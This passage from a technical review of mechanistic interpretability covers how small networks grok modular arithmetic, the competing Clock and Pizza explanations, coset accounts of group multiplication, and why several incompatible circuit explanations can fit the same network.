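During memorisation, the training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting the training pairs without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, the training loss stays low while excluded loss rises, so the network still answers the training pairs correctly but increasingly needs the key frequencies to do so. Test performance improves only in the cleanup phase, after the circuit has formed. Until then, the remains of the memorised solution interfere with the rule on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting everything except the key frequencies raised the network's accuracy during training, which supports this account.

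The other four networks with the same design went through the same phases. All five had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured both losses in 29 similar transformers trained to add modulo 97. They defined the onset of grokking as the first step at which test accuracy reached 95%. Restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before the onset, and excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps before, which is the order we would expect from the first study. But 3,000 steps before the onset, average test accuracy was already 16%, against about 1% for guessing, so part of the measures' apparent lead comes from choosing 95% as the threshold.

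The two papers also interpret the rise in excluded loss differently: Nanda and colleagues place it in circuit formation, while Mehendale and Chopra take it as a sign of cleanup. Excluded loss is computed without the rule's contribution, so it can rise only if the rest of the network gets worse at fitting the training pairs. Some of the memorised solution must therefore be weakening while the circuit is still forming, which means the two phases partly overlap.

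### How far do these measures depend on the weights?

Using logits avoids the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates, because each logit corresponds to a known pair of numbers and a known answer. The same procedure would work on any network that produces logits for this task, including a two-layer MLP.

However, someone who had only the outputs at epoch 5,000 would not know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by analysing the finished network and, in their other runs, from the weights of the neuron-logit map. Because the frequencies differ between runs, the list from one run can't be used for another. Barez and colleagues say that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

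In another version, Nanda and colleagues removed this dependence on the finished network by computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value at each checkpoint. The resulting curves were broadly similar to the originals. This version needs only outputs, but a researcher still has to know that the rule consists of waves.

A fall in restricted loss means that the rule is present in the logits strongly enough to give good answers once everything else is deleted. The full network may still not be answering by the rule. In an extreme case, the ReLU networks trained on corrupted labels contained the right frequencies and phases but got nearly all unseen pairs wrong.

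### Measures taken from the weights

Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all the entries in a list are equal and close to 1 when a single entry accounts for nearly all of the total. They applied it to the strengths of the frequencies in the embedding and in the neuron-logit map. The coefficient (last row of the table above) rose mostly during cleanup.

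The Gini coefficient changes late because it is more sensitive to the shrinking of the other frequencies than to the growth of the key frequencies that the rule uses. Suppose all 56 frequencies start with a strength of 1, which gives a coefficient of 0. If the five key frequencies grow to 3 each, the coefficient rises only to 0.14, because most of the total strength is still in the other 51. If those 51 then shrink to 0.1 each, it rises to 0.66, although the key frequencies haven't changed.

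A low value doesn't rule out generalisation either. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout reached at least about 99.6% test accuracy, even though their coefficients for the embedding were 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks trained with weight decay.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) also measures concentration on a few frequencies, but in Gromov's MLP it rose from the beginning of training. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether this early rise could predict grokking by measuring the IPR in networks that never generalised, including MLPs trained on random labels. It rose in all of them, so a rising IPR doesn't show that grokking will follow.

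Other modular operations need other measures. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, proposed two scores that can be computed from either the embedding or the neuron-logit map. Both start from the strengths of the cosine and the sine at each frequency:

- Fourier Frequency Density is the share of these cosines and sines that are more than half as strong as the strongest one of their kind. A low value means that a few frequencies dominate.
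- Fourier Coefficient Ratio divides the weaker of the cosine and sine at each frequency by the stronger, then averages over all frequencies. A low value means that most frequencies are nearly pure cosines or nearly pure sines.

In one-layer transformers working modulo 97, the density fell as networks grokked addition. The density was less useful for multiplication, because the networks used all the frequencies about equally. But they represented these frequencies mostly with cosines, so the ratio fell instead.

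The discrete logarithm may explain this pattern. A single wave in the logarithm of $n$ is spread evenly over all the ordinary frequencies when the numbers are in their usual order. Its values at $n$ and $-n$ are either always equal or always opposite, so it consists entirely of cosines or entirely of sines. A measure designed for addition can therefore miss a simple rule for multiplication. Furuta and colleagues found no clear pattern for some polynomials that are harder to learn.

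### Does simplification cause grokking?

As networks grok, their weight matrices often become simpler in a way that doesn't depend on Fourier transforms. Mehendale and Chopra measured this using effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. They calculated it from the singular values, which are the strengths of those directions. A matrix with two equally strong directions has an effective rank of 2. If one direction has 75% of the total strength and the other has 25%, the effective rank is 1.75.

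Each of the 29 transformers memorised its training set within 250 steps, but grokking began anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The effective rank of the MLP's input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after grokking began, however late that was. In all 45 runs of the two-layer MLPs, rank started to fall only after grokking began. Seven transformers that memorised without grokking lost 15–23% of their effective rank, compared with about 60% in those that grokked.

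These dates suggest that low rank doesn't cause grokking, but timing alone can't settle the question. Mehendale and Chopra therefore limited the rank of some transformers' weights from the start by replacing a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Splitting a matrix this way can affect training even when it doesn't limit the rank, so their control was a split matrix of full rank. The table gives the results for the MLP's input weights, with five runs for each limit.

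| Rank limit | 128 (control) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average onset in those runs (step) | 14,100 | 14,350 | 16,312 | 16,417 | 12,500 |

The finished networks need only about 13 directions in this matrix, so rank limits of 16 and above should leave enough room for the solution. None of these limits made grokking start earlier on average. Limiting the rank of the embedding was worse, preventing grokking in 15 of 20 runs. This is good evidence that low rank is a consequence or by-product of grokking in these networks.

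The control mattered most in the MLP. Splitting its first matrix without limiting the rank moved the onset of grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,700, and limiting the rank to 64 then delayed the onset to step 2,450. Without the control, the rank limit would have seemed to speed up grokking fivefold, although it actually slowed grokking down.

In the transformers, restricted loss changes first, followed by excluded loss, the 95% accuracy threshold and effective rank. The network doesn't learn to add at a single moment, and these measures can change at different times because they track different things. The rule can be strong enough to work alone before the network stops relying on memorised answers, and some unused directions can remain in the weights after every answer is correct.

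A measure based on accuracy can suggest that a network's function has become simpler when it hasn't. In the MLPs trained with squared error, Mehendale and Chopra counted how many of the 128 directions in the first layer they had to keep to preserve 99% of test accuracy. This number fell from about 110 to 65 after the onset. But keeping all the outputs within 10% of their original values took about 122 directions both before and after. The gap between the right output and the highest wrong one had grown more than fourfold, so larger errors in the outputs could leave the network's answers unchanged.

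### Does grokking need weight decay?

Nanda and colleagues suspected that weight decay drives both circuit formation and cleanup, because the sum of the squared weights fell in both phases. Their runs without weight decay never grokked, and excluded loss didn't rise in those runs, which suggests that the circuit didn't form. Networks also grokked with dropout instead of weight decay, but not with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Gromov's MLPs didn't need regularisation to grok, though it reduced the number of epochs and the amount of training data they needed.

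Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a cause that explains much of the disagreement. Once a network answers every training pair correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy loss further just by scaling up all its logits. This doesn't change any answers, but it makes the gaps between logits very large. If the right logit is 17 higher than a wrong one, softmax adds about 0.00000004 to 1, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the result to exactly 1. When this happens for all the wrong answers, the loss becomes exactly zero, the gradient through the right answer disappears, and learning stops. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

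They tested the explanation in several ways. Higher numerical precision delayed the collapse and allowed more generalisation. Setting the gradient for the right answer to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way as the collapse did. They also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, and both MLPs and transformers then grokked without weight decay. The networks' weights grew substantially during this training, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink. Finally, they removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the logits, and networks trained this way generalised without the usual delay.

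Gromov trained with squared error, which uses no softmax and penalises outputs that overshoot their targets, so this kind of collapse couldn't occur. Mehendale and Chopra's results fit this explanation. Their MLPs trained with squared error reached the onset at about step 12,700 without weight decay and about step 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. With cross-entropy at the same learning rate, only one of five grokked within 100,000 steps.

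Weight decay is therefore not necessary for grokking in general, although Nanda and colleagues' networks did need some form of regularisation. Weight decay can still greatly affect when grokking happens. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that artificially keeping the overall size of the weights high delays grokking without preventing it, so a run that seems never to grok may have stopped too early. In this study, the size of the weights affected the timing far more than the learning rate did. Gning and Dohmatob conclude from their solvable model that timing depends jointly on the initial weights, the strength of the useful signal, the regularisation and the amount of data relative to the number of input features.

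### Can a measure predict when grokking will happen?

Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when test accuracy will jump. Restricted loss shows that a rule is forming, but they know of no threshold at which test accuracy has to rise.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes that, in training with weight decay, the delay is the time regularisation needs to shrink the weights from the size of the memorising solution to that of the generalising one. The delay then depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay alone would halve the weights in about 700 steps. But using this theory to predict the delay in a particular run requires knowing how large the generalising solution's weights will be, and researchers usually learn this from runs that have already grokked.

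Several other measures change before the jump. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) studies the curvature of the loss in directions at right angles to the training path. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, this curvature started to rise sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly a network's activations vary across different directions. Truong and colleagues associate grokking with a fall below a threshold, but the threshold depends on the task, and they don't claim that it carries over to other architectures. An early signal is useful as a warning only if it is absent from networks that never grok, and the IPR signal also appeared in such networks.

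A signal that comes before grokking need not cause it. The first version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) described a form of synchronisation among Fourier components as a causal precursor of grokking. The revised version withdraws this claim. The experiment behind it changed weight decay after synchronisation appeared, but never changed synchronisation itself. The revision also reports that the synchronisation measure is a poor predictor of when grokking happens.

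Even restricted loss gives little advance warning on some tasks. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted the measure to the task of deciding whether two numbers have the same parity. In the four runs they examined, test accuracy stayed at chance for thousands of epochs, but restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. The size of the weight change, which had revealed hidden progress in sparse parity, levelled off early in training.

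Lin and Wang then took a saved network, raised or lowered its weight decay for 500 epochs, restored the original value, and recorded when the network generalised. Early in training, the size of the change had no consistent relation to that timing. In one run, a clear pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy passed 90%. From then on, the more they raised weight decay, the earlier the network generalised, and the more they lowered it, the later it generalised. So something about the training had changed while test accuracy was still at chance and the standard measures showed almost nothing.

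This method can't serve as a practical warning, because each measurement requires training the altered copies until they generalise. The run in this example needed 3,310 copies. Lin and Wang also selected runs with a long, clear delay. Only 105 of the 1,000 networks they trained on this task met their criteria, and they analysed 30 of those.

### Measures that work across tasks

Nanda and colleagues recognised that researchers would need measures that aren't tied to one task. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) propose a set that requires no theory of the algorithm, only the correct answers. They divide a network into its earlier layers, which turn an input into a list of activations, and its final layer, which converts these activations into logits.

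One of their measures is how easily flat boundaries can separate the activations for different answers. They project the activations onto randomly chosen directions and find the smallest number of directions that still allows separation at least half the time. A smaller number means the answers are better separated. In another test, they train a new final layer on the same training examples and compare its accuracy with the original layer's. If the new layer does better, the activations contain useful information that the network isn't yet using well.

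They applied these measures to modular addition, to combining permutations of five objects, and to sparse parity. In all three, the activations improved gradually before test accuracy jumped. The final layer adapted faster, fitting the training examples before the activations were good enough for unseen ones. This result agrees with Nanda and colleagues' evidence of gradual progress and doesn't depend on identifying key frequencies.

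Chou and colleagues also used the measures to identify a case that only looked like grokking. Earlier researchers had reported delayed generalisation on a small set of handwritten digits. Chou's team found that the apparent delay arose because an unusual training set-up had first made the activations worse.

Because these measures are general, they show less about the method a network is learning. They can show that the activations for different answers are becoming easier to separate, but many algorithms could produce that improvement.

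## Can outputs reveal which algorithm a network uses?

As with the two modulo-5 programs, correct answers on every input can't reveal which algorithm a network uses, but logits contain more information. A network that adds modulo 59 produces one answer and 59 logits for each pair of inputs, or 3,481 answers and 205,379 logits in total. Two networks with identical answers can still differ in how strongly they favour the right answer and in which pairs have the narrowest margins.

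Even the full set of logits doesn't determine the algorithm, because a lookup table could produce the same logits. A pattern in the logits can therefore rule out algorithms that would produce a different pattern, but it can't prove that the network uses a particular one.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued that transformers learn two different algorithms for modular addition.

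The Clock is Nanda and colleagues' Fourier multiplication algorithm. For a frequency $k$, with $w=2\pi k/p$, it gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 at the right answer whatever the inputs $a$ and $b$.

The Pizza places the numbers on the same circle, but takes the average of the two points instead of adding their angles:

$$\tfrac12\left(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb\right)=\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

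The sum $a+b$ determines which line through the centre this midpoint lies on, and the difference $a-b$ determines how far it is from the centre. The table shows the three pairs that add up to 2 modulo 5, using frequency 1.

| Pair | Midpoint | Direction | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.309, 0.951) | 72° | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | (−0.250, −0.769) | 252° | 0.809 |
| 0 and 2 | (0.095, 0.294) | 72° | 0.309 |

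The directions 72° and 252° are opposite, so all three midpoints lie on one line. Doubling either direction and removing any full turn gives 144°, the angle of the number 2. For a larger modulus, the region nearest to each answer's line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

The network therefore has to double the midpoint's direction. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Subtracting the size of the midpoint's second coordinate from the size of its first gives roughly $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b))$. Repeating the calculation with axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The network then compares these two values with each candidate, as the Clock does:

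$$\text{logit}_c\approx\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate, so it scales the logits without changing their ranking, unless it is zero. For the three pairs in the table, the Pizza gives the right answer a logit of 1, 0.809 or 0.309, while the Clock gives it 1 every time.

The Pizza algorithm fails on numbers that are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones still give small logits. Using several circles, each with a different frequency, helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of a Pizza network,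 it got 32.8% of the answers right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and a Clock network with three circles got 100%.

### Testing for the two algorithms

The main comparison was between two one-layer transformers that added modulo 59. One had ordinary trained attention, and the other had constant attention, which can't multiply the two embeddings.

One test, distance irrelevance, measures whether the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$. If $L_{a,b}$ is the right answer's logit for the pair $(a,b)$, the score is

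$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_d\mathrm{std}\{L_{a,b}:a-b=d\}}{\mathrm{std}\{L_{a,b}:\text{all }a,b\}}$$

where std is the standard deviation. An ideal Pizza scores 0, because its right logits are equal for all pairs with the same difference. An ideal Clock has no score, because its right logits never vary and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Real Clock networks score high because their right logits vary for other reasons. Zhong and colleagues were surprised to find that the logits in their example depended on $a+b$ when they kept only one circle, and they suspect that the network's last step is imprecise. A high score is therefore evidence against the Pizza, but only indirect evidence for the Clock.

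The other test, gradient symmetricity, compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input numbers' embeddings. Each gradient shows how much the logit would change if each entry of that embedding changed slightly. The test measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction and averages the result over many combinations of inputs and candidate answers. The Pizza uses the embeddings only through their sum, so the two gradients are identical and the score is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number's embedding depends on the other number. At a single frequency, the Clock's formula gives a similarity of $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs.

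Measuring distance irrelevance requires only the logits, while measuring gradient symmetricity requires access to the embeddings and to gradients through the rest of the network. Someone who can only submit whole numbers can't measure gradient symmetricity, because they can't submit a value between 3 and 4.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 99.37% | 0.17 |
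| Trained attention | 33.36% | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues regard a distance irrelevance below about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza. When the tests disagree, they identify a Pizza by its low distance irrelevance and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out a Clock. Even their example Clock network has a gradient symmetricity of 33.36% in the table, well above the ideal Clock's value of zero.

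They also fitted both formulas to the logits of the constant-attention network, keeping one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. So a formula can fit fairly well even when another fits much better. The Clock's waves can explain at most about 81% of the variance in an ideal Pizza's logits. The same waves explained 95% of the variance in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, so those logits probably didn't have the full Pizza pattern.

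Zhong and colleagues had to look at weights to confirm that a network computes the Pizza algorithm's intermediate steps. They chose a network with no attention layer and followed one of its circles through the matrices. That circle used 44 neurons, and their weighted sum closely matched a wave at twice the midpoint's angle. The sum approximates this wave better than the two absolute values in the simple version do.

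### How attention affects the result

Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, the share of trained rather than constant attention, to see what makes a network learn one algorithm or the other. Networks of width 128 mostly learned Pizzas at low rates and Clocks at high rates. In wider networks, the change from Pizzas to Clocks happened at a higher rate. They suggest this is because widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while an attention head still has only one attention weight for each token.

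The attention rate doesn't fully determine which algorithm a network learns. After several tries with ordinary attention at width 1,024, the researchers obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by both tests. In another network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

These results cover only networks whose embeddings formed clear circles, which were about 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks had embeddings that looked like lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. McCracken and colleagues later found that these shapes appear when the two axes of the plot come from different frequencies, so these networks were not necessarily using a different kind of embedding.

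### Do the tests detect multiplication by attention?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neurons receive similar inputs in the two kinds of transformer, which casts doubt on the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. Each input is roughly $\cos(wa+\varphi_1)+\cos(wb+\varphi_2)$. If $\varphi_1=\varphi_2$ in every neuron at a given frequency, the neurons receive only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, they receive information about each point separately.

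In hundreds of trained networks, the two phases were usually close, whether attention was constant or trained. Even the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as their example of a Clock had neuron inputs with the Pizza's structure.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the two tests, using every combination of inputs and candidate answers instead of a random 100. The scores for the two kinds of transformer overlapped on both tests. They also tested an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. It had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, like a Clock, even though it has no attention to multiply the embeddings. The tests therefore seem to detect whether neurons use the same phase for both inputs, not whether attention multiplies the inputs.

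However, the two kinds of transformer differ in degree. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the distance between the two kinds' results on a scale where 0 means identical. The positions of the neurons' strongest responses differed by only 0.03, but the gradient symmetricity scores differed by 0.78. The researchers also report that with trained attention, some neurons already receive a wave in $a+b$, so attention does some of the multiplication before the MLP.

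### The approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

McCracken and colleagues describe the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a single, more general algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor. For example, since 15 = 3 × 5, a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 together determine its remainder modulo 15.

For example, to add 8 and 11 modulo 15, we first work modulo 3, where both numbers leave remainder 2 and their sum leaves 1. The possible answers are then 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. Modulo 5, the numbers leave remainders 3 and 1, so their sum leaves 4 and the possible answers are 4, 9 and 14. Only 4 is in both lists, so it is the answer.

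Each list is a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers that share a remainder. Modulo 15, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every three positions, so it has the same value at 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. A neuron that uses this wave can respond to that whole coset but can't separate its members. Neurons of frequency 3 do the same for remainders modulo 5, and adding the contributions of both groups gives 4 the highest logit.

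A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so no wave repeats exactly before going through all 59 numbers. A wave of frequency 20 that peaks at 10 has the value 1 there, 0.994 at 7 and 13, and 0.977 at 4 and 16. At 9 and 11, its value is −0.53. The numbers 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 form an approximate coset because they share a remainder modulo 3 and the wave has nearly the same value at each. The similarity fades with distance from the peak, and at 55, fifteen steps of three away, the wave is close to zero.

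According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use a few frequencies, have neurons that pick out approximate cosets containing the right answer, and add the results so that the right answer stands out. The Clock and the Pizza would then be two ways of carrying out the same plan. McCracken and colleagues compare them to search programs that store the list of places to visit in different data structures but follow the same search strategy.

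There is good evidence that the neurons have the required form. When the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves, networks kept 100% accuracy across a wide range of learning rates and weight decay settings. This worked for MLPs with up to four layers and for both kinds of transformer, although the later transformer layers also needed waves in $a+b$. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that give approximate cosets, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the exact-coset and approximate-coset neurons.

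The logits also fit the account, because neurons with the same frequency together produce a wave over the candidate answers that peaks at or near the right one. Experiments with moduli up to 4,999 matched the researchers' prediction that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. The exact theorem has the same scaling, because a number $n$ has at most $\log_2 n$ prime factors. This match is weak evidence for a connection with the theorem, since any method that adds up waves of random frequencies would need about as many frequencies.

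The definition of an approximate coset is also broad. A single wave is always positive on one continuous stretch of steps around its circle, so any neuron that computes such a wave automatically activates on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is simple because of the definition they chose. The main experimental finding is that neurons compute single-frequency waves in so many different networks, and the remainder theorem describes what those waves achieve together.

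### Do separately trained networks learn the same method?

Universality is the idea that separately trained networks learn similar features and methods. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested it on a wider range of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality* by training networks to combine the elements of groups. A group is a set of operations that can be done one after another and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Addition modulo $p$ is another example, because adding a number modulo $p$ is a rotation around a circle.

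"A Toy Model of Universality" proposed that networks turn each element $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, using a set of matrices whose products match the results of combining the elements. Such a set is called a representation. The network multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$, then by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer $c$. The logit for $c$ is the trace of the result, or the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is highest when the matrices cancel to leave the identity, which happens at the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes Fourier multiplication.

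Chughtai and colleagues first used only outputs to test which algorithm a network had learned. In a network that combined rearrangements of five objects, two representations predicted 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%. They then found matching patterns in the network's embeddings and neurons. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that encoded the main matrix product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

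"A Toy Model of Universality" reports that MLPs and transformers trained on seven mathematical groups all learned the same general method. But the networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order, even when only the random starting point changed. The paper calls this weak universality. The networks share a family of methods, but studying one network doesn't show which members of the family another will use. In modular addition, for example, the key frequencies vary from network to network.

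In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture on rearrangements of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They found that, before ReLU, almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets.

In one of their examples, a neuron helps check whether two rearrangements, applied one after the other, move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first rearrangement moves that object to an intermediate place, and the second moves the object in some place to place 1. The neuron receives a number for each of these two places, and the numbers cancel exactly when the places are the same. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with opposite signs completes the check. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify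 any rearrangement of five objects.

The logits can't settle this disagreement, because ideal versions of the two methods give the same output probabilities. Suppose a coset network scores each candidate by how many of the five objects it puts in the right place. The right answer scores 5, and a candidate that places only two correctly scores 2. The standard representation, one of the two that Chughtai and colleagues identified, gives exactly these scores minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

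Stander and colleagues report that understanding why the two studies disagreed took extensive work, and conclude that confident interpretation is very difficult even in such a simple setting. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later gave another account of such networks, the ρ-set circuit. McCracken and colleagues take the coset results as support for their own account and conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. They have not tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and general rearrangements.

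### What counts as the same algorithm?

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. The table shows this for transformers with constant and trained attention.

| What the description includes | How to compare the networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Run every pair of inputs | Identical |
| How the right logits depend on $a-b$ | Distance irrelevance | Usually different, with some overlap |
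| How each embedding affects the logits | Gradient symmetricity | Different on average, with some overlap |
| Waves that the first neurons receive | Fit the neurons' inputs and compare phases | Nearly the same |
| Key frequencies | Fourier transform of the logits or weights | Different even between runs of one design |
| Adding waves so that the right answer stands out | Replace neurons with fitted waves | The same |

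A broader description covers more networks but predicts less about each one. The approximate remainder algorithm applies to every network in the table, but it doesn't predict which sums will have the narrowest margins. The Pizza formula does, because it gives small logits when the two numbers being added are nearly opposite on the circle. A researcher also needs to know a network's key frequencies to find those pairs.

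## Can several incompatible explanations fit the same network?

Two descriptions of a network can both be true if one is more detailed than the other, as with the Pizza algorithm and the broader account based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The harder case is when two explanations at the same level of detail contradict each other but pass the same tests. A standard of evidence identifies an explanation if only one explanation can pass it. Correct answers alone, for instance, don't identify an algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same answers.

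Méloux and colleagues took identifiability from statistics and asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability satisfy this criterion. They count two explanations as incompatible if both aim to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

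Méloux and colleagues trained MLPs on logic tasks, keeping the networks small enough to list candidate explanations instead of sampling them. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR without error. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation specifies which simpler operations the network combines. For example, the network might compute "a or b" and "not both", then check that both are true, or it might compute "a without b" and "b without a", then check that either is true. They list 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

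They tested two strategies that cover much of the research in this field. In "where then what", the researcher first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after everything else is deleted. The researcher then interprets each neuron in the circuit as a logical operation on the neurons before it. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits had perfect accuracy, and each had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

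A neuron that adds two binary inputs can have several interpretations. Its value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count values above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we count only values above 1.5, it computes AND. The weights alone don't determine which threshold to use.

"What then where" starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for activations that play the role of its intermediate values. The test is an interchange intervention, which replaces an intermediate value with its value from a different input. Take the formula that requires both "a or b" and "not both":

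| Input | "a or b" | "not both" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0, with "a or b" taken from 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula predicts an output of 1 after the swap, although the right answer for both inputs is 0. If the network also outputs 1 when the matching activations are swapped, the match passes for this pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that pass. This test is much stricter than comparing final answers, but Méloux and colleagues still found perfect matches for the only two formulas they tried on the XOR network, in 159 different placements.

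The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

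The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in a slightly different set of neurons as a separate explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding an idle variable to a faithful description, or changing the coordinates of an intermediate value, always gives another faithful description. The more serious finding is that two different formulas passed the interchange test perfectly. Missing data can't explain this, since the researchers had all the weights and could run any intervention.

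### Looking at one part of a transformer

In larger models, researchers sometimes inspect a single part, such as one head's attention pattern or one weight matrix. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what such a part can reveal by training transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets, such as "[()]". A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Programmers normally solve this with a stack of open brackets, and earlier researchers had reported attention heads that seemed to do the same by attending to the last unmatched bracket.

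Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task without any such head. It needs balance, meaning that the two brackets of a matched pair must cancel each other out in the second layer's attention, so that they have no effect on later predictions. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders would add up when the same pair was inserted thousands of times. Because normalisation limits the length of the total vector, they would eventually drown out the information about which bracket is still open. A model that predicts correctly at every length can therefore leave no remainder.

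This proof assumes that the first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket, and that every bracket contributes something after normalisation. The converse, that balance is enough, holds for a particular construction with a six-layer MLP after the attention.

Many attention patterns are balanced, including a uniform one with equal attention to every earlier symbol. Models that Wen and colleagues restricted to this pattern reached over 99% accuracy. Ordinary training also produced patterns that differed greatly between models. The researchers trained models from 40 random starting points and summed the squared differences between their attention patterns on one sequence. The average difference between two models was 2.20, or 2.27 without position information, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. All the models were at least 97% accurate. The difference fell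 to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer in the simple form that the proof assumes, so the near-random result depends on the set-up.

Balance was more informative than the attention patterns, and someone looking for a stack in those patterns would have missed it. The trained models did much worse on sequences about 16 times longer than those in training, and the less balanced ones tended to do worst. Adding a penalty that encouraged balance improved their accuracy.

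Wen and colleagues' other main theorem concerns two transformers that compute different functions, and a much larger transformer with random weights and four times as many layers. With high probability, we can turn the large transformer into a close approximation of either small one by setting some of its weights to zero. We can also pick any one weight matrix in the large transformer and make it identical in the two finished versions. This works because the large transformer has spare layers that only need to pass information along unchanged. If the chosen matrix is in one of these spare layers in both versions, it can be the same in both. Someone who inspects only that matrix can't tell which function the network computes.

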